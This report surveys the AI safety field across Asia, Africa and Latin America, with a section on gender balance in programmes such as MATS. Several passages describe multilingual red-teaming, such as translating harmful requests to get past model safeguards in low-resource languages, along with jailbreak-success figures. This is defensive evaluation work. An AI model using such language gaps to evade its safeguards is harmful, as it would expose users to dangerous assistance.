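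AI Safety Tokyo runs a monthly discussion group in English and refers people who prefer Japanese to ALIGN's group. It compares its meetings to seminars for an introductory course that universities don't yet offer. It also started the Technical AI Safety conference in Tokyo in April 2024 with the company Noeon Research, according to the *Tokyo AI Safety 2025 Call for Papers*. The second, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* (2025), drew 169 people to an afternoon of talks and posters. The third, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (2026), took place in Oxford, with Noeon still a partner and MATS as sponsor. Tokyo's community lost one of its few events of that size, though a single change of venue is weak evidence of a trend.

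The government institute and this community seem to have few formal ties. All five of the institute's official research partners are public bodies.

### South Korea

South Korea's government put its AI safety institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory, and opened it in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The institute started with eight staff, all on loan from ETRI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. It planned to reach 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. ETRI gave the institute premises and engineers from its first day, but the newspaper reported that it was already short of people for international work.

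The director, Kim Myung-joo, said in October 2025 that funding would rise sharply in 2026 and pay for more testing, as Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, without giving an amount. The country's total AI budget nearly tripled to 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) in 2026, but that figure covers computing centres and developing Korean models, so it can't be used to estimate safety spending.

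Kim told reporters at the launch that the institute would not act as a regulator and would make sure safety rules didn't hold Korean companies back abroad. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* lists three sections, which deal with policy and international work, evaluation, and basic research. Some of what the institute publishes is far from technical work. For a forecast in May 2026, *네 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026), its staff mapped the terms in three months of news coverage as a network and used three measures to calculate which were most central. "Governance" came first on all three. The analysis shows what journalists were discussing but doesn't assess the safety of any model.

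Another team at ETRI led the writing of an international standard for testing AI systems, which ETRI says took more than five years. A list of safety organisations might include the institute but miss this team, although both are part of ETRI.

Universities joined mainly as partners. The heads of KAIST's AI research institute and of a centre for trustworthy AI at Seoul National University attended the opening, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, and the safety institute formed a consortium of 24 companies, universities and other bodies. Korean researchers publish on robustness and harmful output, but a visible community working on severe risks is harder to find. FAR.AI, a Berkeley non-profit, held one of its alignment workshops in Seoul in 2026. Of the 11 speakers listed on the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) page, only Kim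 came from a Korean institution. The others included people from OpenAI, Tsinghua, MIT and ETH Zurich.

The AI Basic Act could change this by creating demand. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and it took effect in January 2026. It gives the institute a legal basis, requires developers of models trained with extremely large amounts of computing to assess and reduce their risks, and imposes duties on companies that use AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare and lending. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes preparations during 2025 as insufficient, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

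Companies will need people to document risks, test products and deal with officials. Those are mostly compliance jobs, so the law will probably add more people to safety work, broadly defined, than to research on catastrophic risks.

### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore's government named an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the country's AI safety institute. The centre began in 2022 with S$50 million from public funders for research on privacy and other technologies that help people trust digital systems. The institute therefore started with academic staff, though they had mostly worked on problems other than AI safety.

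Singapore specialises in testing how models behave in Asian languages and cultures. In late 2024 the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a red-teaming challenge in which people from nine Asian countries, including China, India, Japan and South Korea, tried to draw culturally biased answers from four models. The exercise has continued, and the Japan AI Safety Institute says it brought private Japanese security companies to take part in January 2026. The challenge gives dozens of people in the region some experience of safety testing, but it lasts days, and then they go back to their other jobs.

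Singapore has had more influence by bringing people together. In April 2025, during the week of a major machine-learning conference in the city, the government hosted over 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on what safety researchers should study. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides the field into three parts. Risk assessment covers measuring what a system can do and how much harm might follow. Development covers ways to specify what a system should do, build it to do that, and verify the result. Control covers ways to monitor and stop a system in use.

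The three parts form successive lines of defence, so that a failure in one need not lead to a disaster. The participants also tried to identify work that rivals could share. They compared such rivals to aircraft makers, who compete for customers but exchange safety information because a crash damages them all. In AI, for example, a government or company could share methods of verifying what a system does without revealing how to build a more powerful model.

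The document probably reflects what leading researchers in China and the West can agree on better than a purely Western list would. However, it doesn't commit anyone to spend money, and like the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, it shows only what the participants think.

Singapore is well suited to such meetings. Its government has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and American and Chinese citizens can make short visits without a visa. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, a community office similar to LISA in London but smaller, provides a local meeting place with desks, courses and events. The weakness of this model is that visitors leave, and because Singapore has only about six million residents and high rents, it will be easier to host the field's meetings there than to employ many of the people who attend.

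### India

The Indian government announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme to promote AI. The institute follows a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central body sets themes and selects projects, and universities, companies and other organisations do the research. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser stressed that the work would use Indian data and suit the country's social and linguistic diversity.

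The first eight projects covered subjects such as machine unlearning (making a model forget part of its training data), bias, privacy and tools for auditing algorithms, the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. A second call drew more than 400 proposals, according to The Mainstream's *IndiaAI Selects Five Projects to Advance Safe and Trusted AI*, and the government chose five in October 2025. ETV Bharat reported that three deal with deepfakes or forgeries, one with gender bias in language models that advise farmers, and one with red-teaming tools. Most of these 13 projects would count as AI ethics or product security under a narrow definition of AI safety.

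India's technology industry employs more than five million people, and by ETO's count its output of AI safety articles grew faster from 2019 to 2024 than China's or the United States'. But very little of the government's AI money goes to safety. The government's AI mission has ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years, Tech Observer reports. Its original breakdown gave ₹20.46 crore, or 0.2%, to the part that covers safe and trusted AI. That would be about $500,000 a year, although the government may have added to it since.

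Universities offer some posts. IIT Madras has a Centre for Responsible AI under Balaraman Ravindran, and IIT Jodhpur leads one of the new deepfake projects. Ravindran also chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. But the projects are temporary, and a graduate who wants a career in alignment has few potential employers without going abroad or working remotely for a foreign group.

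In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the latest in the series that began in Britain in 2023. Its organisers focused more on the uses of AI and access to it than on extreme risks, but safety researchers held events around it, including AI Safety Connect Day. A month later the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described the institute mainly in terms of the stakeholders it would connect and the tools under development.

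### The international network of institutes

Government institutes work together through a network that the United States launched in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and neither is India, although the network held its fifth meeting alongside the Delhi summit.

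The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain now coordinates it. The American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier. Kim told Yoo that the institutes were shifting their focus from theoretical threats towards security risks such as malicious use.

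Joint tests are the network's most concrete work, and Singapore and Japan have done much of it. In the second exercise, the institutes tested two open models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated a shared set of harmful requests, collected the models' answers, and had another model judge whether each answer was acceptable. Speakers of each language then checked those judgements. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the automatic judge made enough mistakes that people still had to check it. In a third exercise, the institutes used the same approach to test AI agents for leaks of private information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The network published reports on both exercises in July 2025.

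These exercises are a good reason for small institutes to exist. A team in Tokyo or Nairobi can find failures that a much larger one in London would miss, because its members speak the local language and know what counts as an insult or a plausible scam. But translating and checking prompts takes only a few people a few months, so a country can be active in the network for years without building its own research group.

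### Institute first or researchers first

All four countries founded an institute without waiting for a research community to form, and all four gained something by moving early. Japan's institute was able to sign a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in 2025, and Singapore and South Korea had seats in the international network of AI safety institutes from its first meeting. An informal group of researchers couldn't have obtained either the agreement or a seat.

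An institute can't quickly produce the people it needs. Japan opened one within about two months of Kishida's instruction, but it still had only about 30 staff two years later. Britain's institute grew faster partly because it could recruit from Google DeepMind and Oxford, where researchers had worked on severe risks for years. A Japanese or Korean director who wants to hire someone with five years' experience in alignment research has few candidates at home.

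Growing a community first has the opposite weakness. The Tokyo groups attracted people who cared about AI safety and gave them a place to discuss it, but had few jobs to offer. Without salaries, the most committed members will tend to leave for Britain or California, or treat safety as a hobby.

Japan and India face different obstacles, so they need different remedies. Japan now has more money than its institute can spend on its own staff. Permanent university posts and doctoral places would probably help more than another round of contracts, though the results would take four or five years to appear. The 400 proposals in India suggest that many people there want to do the work, but the country has funds for very few of them. Many of the proposals were surely weak, and most may have had little to do with catastrophic risks. But if one in ten was good, the government turned away about 35 usable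 projects. A foreign funder could start by asking to read the rejected proposals.

Without staff and budget figures for South Korea's institute, it is hard to tell whether it is short of money, people or both. Singapore has an institute with academic roots and an unusual ability to bring rivals together, and it next needs to give some of them a reason to stay.

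## Building safety research in Africa, Latin America and elsewhere in the Global South

In most of the Global South (Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia), students and volunteers rather than governments started the first safety groups, usually with money from foreign donors. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and no Latin American government runs an institute. Most of these groups train newcomers and employ few researchers, so a count of researchers by employer will largely miss them.

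### Groups in Africa

The ILINA Program in Nairobi began in about 2022. Its 12-week seminar, held in Nairobi or online for people elsewhere in Africa, introduces undergraduates to large, neglected problems. ILINA (2024) reported that alumni had gone on to programmes including GovAI's fellowship in Britain and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City. ILINA also offers a fellowship for early-career researchers, and invited applications for governance and technical tracks until February 2026 (*Junior Research Fellowship*).

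Cape Town has more AI safety activity than any other African city. AI Safety South Africa runs courses and a fellowship there. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace, and Security opened at the University of Cape Town (UCT) in September 2025, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. UCT leads the hub jointly with the Global Centre on AI Governance, and British and Canadian government bodies fund the programme it belongs to, according to the university's *Join us for the launch of the African Hub on AI Safety*. The hub studies AI-related violence against women and develops tools to detect disinformation in African languages. Much of this work would count as AI ethics under a narrow definition of safety. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as biology and philosophy into AI safety, chose Cape Town for its first winter fellowship, from November 2026 to February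 2027.

Groups elsewhere are newer or smaller. AI Safety Hub Nigeria started in 2025 with a leadership team of six. It offers a free four-week online course and planned to open student groups at four to six universities in its first year. In *Building Africa's Pipeline Into Global AI Safety*, the hub asks donors to fund that first year. Volunteers run AI Safety East Africa. Its organiser, Kyalo, reports in *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* that it taught 40 people from six countries in 2025 and that 22 of them finished.

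### A fellowship in Cape Town

AI Safety South Africa is the best documented of these groups. It describes itself in Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on a website where people raise money for projects. In 2025 it had three operations staff, including its founder, Leo Hyams, and a strategic director. It had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute for research on evaluations. (A donation page for the Cape Institute for Safe AI describes a similar mission, so anyone counting organisations should check whether this is the same group under another name.)

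The fellowship ran for three months from January 2026 and focused on cooperative AI, which includes how AI systems behave towards one another and how they might help people cooperate. It recruited internationally and accepted ten of more than 1,000 applicants, or about 1%, compared with 4.3% at MATS in summer 2025.

Fellows received $3,000 a month, private accommodation, workday meals and help with travel, according to the advertisement *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. MATS pays $5,000 a month. The full cost in Cape Town was about $20,500 per fellow, of which 46% went to stipends, 10% to accommodation and 8% to a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages donations for a group. The organisers at first had money for only six fellows and later found enough for ten, which would have cost about $205,000 at the same rate.

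The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Six of those eight countries are outside Africa, so at most four of the ten fellows came from African countries. This fits the organisers' plan to make Cape Town an international hub, partly for researchers who struggle to get visas elsewhere.

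Two fellows built a tool to test whether AI agents can find out people's views and represent them faithfully in a discussion. Another designed a benchmark for whether agents share private information appropriately. The fellows presented their work as posters in April, so it is too early to judge the cohort by its publications or jobs. Hyams reported that the organisation's earlier work had helped at least ten people decide to move into AI safety, including a software engineer at BlueDot, a MATS fellow, and people with papers at two large AI conferences. Hyams was also lead author of a workshop paper at NeurIPS in 2025.

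### Latin America and South-East Asia

The largest safety community in Latin America is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, with a couple of hundred members around the city's main university. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 survey by a Brazilian researcher, describes the hub's courses, weekly workshops and six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Members have published on whether reading a model's written reasoning can reveal bad behaviour, and on how two AI systems might debate so that a person can judge their answers. Most of this work came out of hackathons and conference workshops.

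Two better-known programmes have closed: Condor Camp, founded by Brazilians, and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, where some ILINA alumni had gone. Brazil still has AI Safety Brazil, which works on topics from bias to catastrophic risk, and CEGIA, which raises safety questions in governance debates. The survey found no university laboratory in Latin America that specialises in technical alignment. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil come fairly close with MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese. It showed that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend heavily on which minority group the request targets.

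In Mexico and Colombia, the clearest evidence of activity comes from a 2026 hackathon that Apart Research organised across the Global South. AI Safety México, Montalvo and colleagues ran two of its sites, which they describe in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (2026). At the Bogotá site, 33 people came on the first day and 25 submitted a report, according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. Colombian teams won three of the six top prizes, but the organisers had set aside three for Latin America, so the result doesn't show how they compare with teams from Africa or Asia. A regional network, LANAIS, has board members from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Ecuador.

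In South-East Asia, the most visible research comes from people who work on language technology. AI Singapore, a national programme, has worked with VISTEC, a research university in Thailand, on safety tests in the region's languages. Groups devoted to AI safety are harder to find outside Singapore. WhiteBox Research, a non-profit in Manila, began training people in interpretability in 2023.

### Mentors, computing, money and emigration

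Few people in these regions have enough experience to supervise safety research. None of the eight mentors the Cooperative AI Foundation names for the Cape Town fellowship works at an African institution. In Latin America, the oldest group in the 2026 survey started only in 2022. Only two of the 13 people at the Bogotá site who answered a survey beforehand had published any AI safety work, and the organiser had never done safety research. Mentors abroad can supervise online, but the fellowships in Berkeley and London compete for the same mentors.

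Computing power is also scarce. The Cape Town budget set aside 2% for it, or about $410 per fellow for the whole programme, while MATS offers $8,000 a month. Lambda, a computing company, also gave Cape Town access to its processors, so fellows had more than the budget covered, but a programme can't count on such gifts. The University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus* describes an African Compute Initiative that aims to give researchers more processors. Even established teams have to economise. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten African languages, tested responses to harmful requests in only some of its models because of the cost.

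Funding often depends on personal connections. ILINA wanted to pay its junior fellows $12,000 each, about what it said other existential risk fellowships paid. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* lists the appeal as still $79,950 short of its goal. One supporter, who already knew the work of ILINA's founder, Cecil Abungu, described backing it as "betting on the founder". AI Safety East Africa asked for only $5,000 on the same website and had raised nothing with 29 days left. Donors may have had good reasons not to fund it, but a volunteer group has few ways to persuade them if nobody abroad has worked with it.

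Relying on a few foreign donors creates other problems. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of safety work in Latin America, has given roughly $800,000 to build it up, by the regional survey's estimate. National science councils there pay for AI research but have no identifiable budget for safety. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a large donor to effective altruism, forced effective altruists in the region to cancel outreach. Local universities are also wary of serving an American agenda, which makes it harder for safety groups to find a permanent home.

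Many of the most successful people leave. The survey names researchers from Brazil, Argentina and Peru who now work at institutes such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. One reader who had looked at the options for young people in Chile thought most of the best opportunities to have an impact were in the US, China, the UK or the EU. Nobody seems to have counted how many trained researchers leave or later return. Emigrants can still mentor people at home or study problems that matter there. *AfriGuard* has two lead authors who work at a German university but belong to Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages.

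### Weaker safeguards outside English

Much of the research that depends on these regions concerns the safety of language models in low-resource languages, those with little text for a model to learn from. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mainly in English, and the training carries over poorly to these languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), whose first authors are at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon, reviewed 50 studies and found that this problem persists. It also found fewer safety tests for African languages than for other groups of languages. Tests translated from English often miss harms that depend on local culture. In one example, a model that answered in Hausa, a major West African language, presented toxic local products as safe.

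The safety gap between languages seems to have narrowed. In an often-cited 2023 experiment, GPT-4 complied with 79% of harmful requests translated into low-resource languages, compared with under 15% for languages with plenty of text. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small open model in English and five other languages. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 requests in English and 35 of the 375 in the other languages (9.3%). With only 75 English requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%, so the real gap could be smaller. The 79% and 9.3% come from different models, so they don't establish a trend. The 79% is also higher because it counts a request as successful if any one of several languages worked.

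*AfriGuard*, published in October 2026, has the newest figures for African languages. Azime and colleagues had an AI judge score, from 0 to 100, how well models handled risk in ten African languages and in English. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. A larger open model scored 68.5 and 87.5, and one small open model scored 32.2 and 76.0. OpenAI made both the judge and the top model, so the top score may be somewhat inflated, but the gap between the best closed model and the small open ones is too large for that to explain. The gap matters because people who can't afford the best models may use the small ones.

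Sometimes a model scored low because its Amharic or Wolof, for example, was too poor for its answer to be useful, rather than because it gave dangerous help. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would make such a model look safe, but the danger could appear once its language skills improved.

The study relied on people who knew the languages and countries. Three native speakers per language judged whether each request was safe, and annotators corrected the machine translations. But Grok 3, an American model, generated the scenarios, so the test may miss harms that only local people would think of. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) instead asked native speakers in seven South-East Asian countries to write some of the requests. The 20 models they tested were 5 to 6 points worse at recognising harmful requests in the region's languages than in English.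 Annotators sometimes disagreed about what was harmful. Some Thais considered criticism of the royal family acceptable and others didn't, so the researchers added a "sensitive" label for such cases.

Using better data, Azime and colleagues trained a filter that is small enough to run on cheap hardware and performs competitively with models up to 30 times its size. Researchers in South-East Asia built *SEA-Guard* (2026), a similar safeguard for eight languages, after finding that existing safeguards let through a request that assumed all Indonesians were Muslim.

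Some of the field's vocabulary doesn't exist in these languages either. In *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety*, a translator describes trying to explain an AI safety idea on a flyer for schoolchildren in northern Nigeria. Hausa had no established term for it, so the translator had to borrow words or use rough equivalents, which often failed.

### Seats on two international panels

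Governments have given these regions more places on expert panels than their share of safety organisations would suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has an advisory panel with members from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The table counts the UN panel's members by the country listed for each in the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

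| Region | Safety report panel (of 29 countries) | UN panel (of 40 members) | Approximate share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 (10%) | 8 (20%) | 19% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 (10%) | 4 (10%) | 8% |
| South-East Asia, including Singapore | 3 (10%) | 2 (5%) | 9% |

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the African members of the safety report's panel. The panel grew out of the 2023 British summit, so membership still depends largely on which countries were invited to that meeting. The panel gives technical feedback, but the chair and the writers control the text.

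Africa's share of the UN panel is close to its share of the world's population, but at least four of the eight African members work at universities in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States. The member from Saint Kitts and Nevis also works at an American university. Emigrants may know their home countries well, but counting them by nationality is a poor way to measure where research happens. No official biography of the eight African members mentions catastrophic risk, so their appointment is also weak evidence that Africans have joined the part of the field that studies it.

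### Catastrophic risk or present harm

Researchers from these regions disagree about what safety work there should put first. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Tech Policy Press), Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa calls worries about deception, biological attacks and loss of control "legitimate concerns". But she argues that many of the harms Africans experience come from how institutions use AI and whom they use it on: "risk is relational and does not reside in code alone." Laboratory tests of a model would miss these harms. Chinasa Okolo, an AI governance researcher, said at the hub's launch that "Western-centric approaches" had dominated AI safety and often excluded the realities of the Global South (*UCT launches African hub to lead AI safety and governance debates*, UCT News, 2025).

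ILINA's research questions for its 2025 fellows include how to make governments in the Global South "more concerned about the existential risks" of highly capable AI, and how those governments could influence its development. This would mean changing current priorities. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of African AI policies, found that they mostly treat AI as a means of development and that their safety provisions focus overwhelmingly on near-term harms.

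The two positions overlap. Okolo, ILINA's Abungu and Joanna Wiaterek argued in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (2025) that the risks of advanced AI would probably hit Africa disproportionately hard and that the continent needs its own experts. The Latin American survey finds common ground in gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose control of their economies and governments as AI makes them less necessary. Latin Americans have long had similar worries about depending on foreign technology and losing national control over decisions.

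People disagree more sharply about how to spend scarce money and staff time. Some critics of existential-risk research say it draws attention and funding away from people whom AI already harms. In Africa and Latin America, though, much of the money for work on catastrophic risk comes from donors who might not have funded work on hiring software or surveillance. The groups' priorities may also reflect what donors will pay for. The donors behind AI Safety South Africa's fellowship care mainly about severe risks, while British and Canadian aid money supports the hub's work on violence and disinformation. A funder could find out what local researchers would choose by offering grants for either kind of work on equal terms and comparing the proposals.

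## Measuring the gender balance and finding where it arises

Few AI safety organisations publish the gender of their staff. The best substitute is to follow one group through selection and compare it with the career stages before and after. At MATS, women are about 29% of applicants and 28% of those who pass, so selection accounts for very little of the gap. Women's share seems to be much lower among senior researchers, and it isn't clear how much of that drop comes from women leaving.

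### Following applicants through MATS

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers four cohorts, from winter 2024–25 (7.0) to summer 2026 (10.0). It gives the number of applicants of each gender and how many of them passed the mentors' bar, meaning roughly that a mentor thought them good enough for a place.

| Cohort | Applicants who gave a gender | Women among them | Women who passed | Men who passed |
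|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 517 | 126 (24%) | 14 (11.1%) | 31 (8.2%) |
| 8.0 | 845 | 228 (27%) | 12 (5.3%) | 42 (7.0%) |
| 9.0 | 700 | 205 (29%) | 21 (10.2%) | 45 (9.3%) |
| 10.0 | 1,373 | 430 (31%) | 30 (7.0%) | 76 (8.3%) |
| All four | 3,435 | 989 (28.8%) | 77 (7.8%) | 194 (8.2%) |

Women were 77 of the 278 people who passed, or 27.7%, and seven were non-binary. The gap between men and women in this programme comes mostly from who applies. If women had passed at the men's rate, about 81 would have passed, or one more per cohort. If men and women had applied in equal numbers and kept their actual pass rates, about 49% of the men and women who passed would have been women.

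Women did better than men in two cohorts and worse in the other two. Allowing for chance, a woman's odds of passing over the whole period could have been anywhere from about a quarter lower to about a quarter higher than a man's. A modest bias in either direction could therefore go unnoticed, but a large one probably couldn't. *Selecting Talent* (Farré and Ortega, 2019) found that women's success rate in a prestigious graduate fellowship was 36% lower than men's, and that women's lower grades explained only about a third of the difference. A gap that large at MATS would have shown up in these numbers.

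The MATS pattern looks more like that of British research grants in engineering and the physical sciences, where women's share also fell more at application than at selection. In 2022–23, women were 20% of academics in these fields, 17% of lead applicants and 16% of grant winners, according to UKRI, the national funding body.

For cohort 10.0, MATS used a partly blinded central review in which a language model scored much of the material. Women did slightly worse than men, but the difference is well within what chance could produce, so there is no sign that the new process helped or harmed them.

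Men and women could pass at equal rates even if the selection process treated them unequally. If women apply only when they are very well qualified, while men also apply when they are less qualified, the women in the pool will be stronger on average and should pass more often. MATS could check for this by comparing the pass rates of men and women with similar scores.

### How far the MATS data can be trusted

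The gender table leaves out about two in five applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 5,838 completed applications for the same four cohorts, but only 3,435 (59%) included a gender. Women would be 25% of all applicants if they were 20% of those who gave no gender, and 33% if they were 40%, so men would be a clear majority in either case.

The table also covers only completed applications. In summer 2025, roughly 40% of those who entered the first stage never finished applying. If women dropped out more often than men, perhaps because they had less free time for tests and work trials, the table would make it look as if fewer women had applied. MATS could check for this by counting the women at the start of each stage.

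For cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, MATS had to use a proxy for passing the bar. Leaving those two out changes little, since women were 31% of applicants in the other two cohorts and 29% of those who passed. Seven of 70 non-binary applicants passed, but these numbers are too small to interpret because the true rate could be anything from 5% to 19%.

Women's share of applicants rose with every cohort in the table, but it had not risen steadily before that. It was about 18% in winter 2023–24 and 28% in summer 2024, then fell to 24% in the table's first cohort. Women's share of those selected has not risen. It was 30% in 7.0 and 28% in 10.0, though this comparison is weak because only 14 women passed in 7.0.

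MATS is also a single programme. The closest comparison is ARENA, which teaches technical safety skills at LISA in London. Women were 10 of its 29 participants in early 2026, up from 6 of 27 in the previous round. That difference of four people could easily be chance. ARENA doesn't give the gender of its roughly 370 applicants, so we can't tell whether the change came from who applied or who got in.

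### Women's share at earlier and later stages

Gender balance is easy to measure at the stages before a fellowship because many people study or publish on AI, but the data for later stages come from small or old samples. The figures below on degrees and authors come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on AI.

| Stage | Women's share |
|---|---|
| US graduates in AI software subjects, 2024 | 27% of bachelor's degrees, 36% of master's, 31% of doctorates |
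| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 28% in the US, 27% in the UK |
| MATS, four cohorts to summer 2026 | 29% of applicants, 28% of those who passed |
| MATS fellows, winter 2023–24 | About 20% |
| Respondents to a 2024 survey of alignment researchers | About 10% |
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | About 8% |

The gender balance of MATS applicants looks much like that of AI in general. In cohort 9.0, 35% of applicants had a bachelor's degree, 36% a master's and 28% a doctorate. If the people at each level had the same gender mix as American AI graduates, about 31% of applicants would have been women. The actual figure was 29%. This rough estimate suggests that most of the gender gap already exists by the time people finish an AI degree, but many applicants studied in other countries or other subjects, so the match could be partly luck.

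It also suggests that a fellowship can achieve only so much by advertising to the same computer science departments. Women earn nearly 60% of all American degrees, so a programme that recruits from law, psychology or public policy has a more balanced pool to draw on. Governance programmes can do this more easily than interpretability programmes.

Women's share of AI authors and inventors has stayed flat since 2010 in almost every country that Stanford HAI covers, though its data exclude China. Estimates of women's share of the field depend heavily on the method. MacRae's *AI Research Suffering Gender Diversity Crisis* reports an older study by the innovation foundation Nesta, which found that fewer than 14% of AI researchers were women. A widely quoted figure for the whole AI workforce is 22%. A safety organisation can therefore look good or bad against "the AI average" depending on which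 average is used.

The share of women in the 2024 survey is far below the share among applicants, and there are at least two possible explanations. One is that today's senior researchers entered the field years ago, when newcomers may have been even more heavily male. Another is that women have been less likely than men to stay and advance.

In winter 2023–24, MATS had about four men for every woman among its fellows and 12 for every woman among its mentors. Whether women were less likely than men to become mentors depends on the gender mix when the mentors entered the field, which is unknown. If it was four to one, as among the fellows, women must have been only a third as likely as men to become mentors, but if it was already 12 to one, they could have been equally likely.

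A new count of mentors would help to separate the two explanations, because people who entered around 2023 are now becoming senior. If women were still under 10% of mentors in 2028, timing would be a poor explanation. However, MATS's recruitment process could slow the change. MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which it picks advisors, who pick mentors, who pick fellows, so established people have a say in who joins them.

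### Leaders and other senior staff

No study seems to have measured the gender of senior safety staff, but public lists allow a rough count. ARENA's report on its early 2026 round names nine different guest speakers, most of them from safety teams and organisations. Two appear to be women, judging by the report's wording or the usual gender of their first names. One wrong guess would change the share of women from 22% to 11% or 33%. This method doesn't work for ARENA's own staff list, because several first names are ambiguous or given only as an initial.

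The roughly 100 mentors in a MATS cohort would be a much better sample. Whoever counts them should use the pronouns people give on their own pages, record unknowns separately, and ask someone else to repeat the count.

The frontier labs have few enough top leaders to count directly. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are men, and one of Anthropic's seven founders is a woman.

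The wider industry has a similar pattern. An August 2026 LinkedIn study, reported by CIO Dive, found that women were 26% of the people hired for AI jobs in the US in 2025, but 20% of heads of AI and 18% of people in "technical staff" positions. Across 27 countries, they held 13% of top executive posts in AI at AI companies. Women also had a smaller share of AI roles at AI companies (27%) than at other companies (31%), according to Carrier Management (2026). Fortune (2025) found that 15% of directors at 140 well-funded private AI companies in California were women, and that more than 40% of the companies' boards had no women.

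Universities show some of the same drop. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) covers 15,337 papers from three major conferences on language technology. Women were the last author, usually the senior one, on 21.7% of them. The shortage of senior women in AI safety is therefore probably due partly to a shortage of senior women in AI, although women's 8% share of mentors is lower still.

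### Governance and technical roles

Women are probably better represented in governance than in technical work, but there is little direct evidence. Among MATS applicants, women are more likely than men to choose governance. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where women are 52% of staff and 56% of senior civil servants, according to the department's *2025 Gender Pay Gap Report* (2025). The report doesn't give separate figures for the institute, whose technical teams are unlikely to be as balanced because they recruit from labs and computer science departments.

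AI ethics may also have a higher share of women than technical safety. In *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026), women were 40% of the language technology researchers who listed bias as an interest, 34% of those who listed ethics and 30% of those who listed fairness.

This affects any claim about the field as a whole. If women held 15% of the 604 technical jobs on McAleese's list and 40% of the other 489, they would hold 26% of all the jobs listed. Counting only technical staff would then give a figure 11 percentage points lower than counting everyone at the same organisations.

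### Why women leave or stay away

Evidence about women in AI safety itself is scarce. The founder of Athena, a mentoring programme for women in alignment, argued that the field had "a very specific culture" that needed to change to keep qualified researchers. She relied mainly on her own interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism, which are relevant but don't let outsiders check how common the problems were.

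The evidence on AI workplaces in general is better. Duan, Freeman and McNeese (2026) interviewed 30 AI professionals, 22 of them women, for *Beyond a Neutral Tool or Teammate*. Almost all the women said that colleagues often interrupted or talked over them. One man recalled that the team brushed off a female developer's suggestion to change a model's input, then seriously discussed a similar idea when a male engineer raised it ten minutes later.

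Another man said colleagues dismissed a female engineer's urgent safety concern in a meeting and accepted it only after she raised it privately. In a safety team, such a delay could be harmful as well as unfair. Duan and colleagues deliberately favoured interviewees from teams with more men than women, so the interviews show what happens in such teams but not how often.

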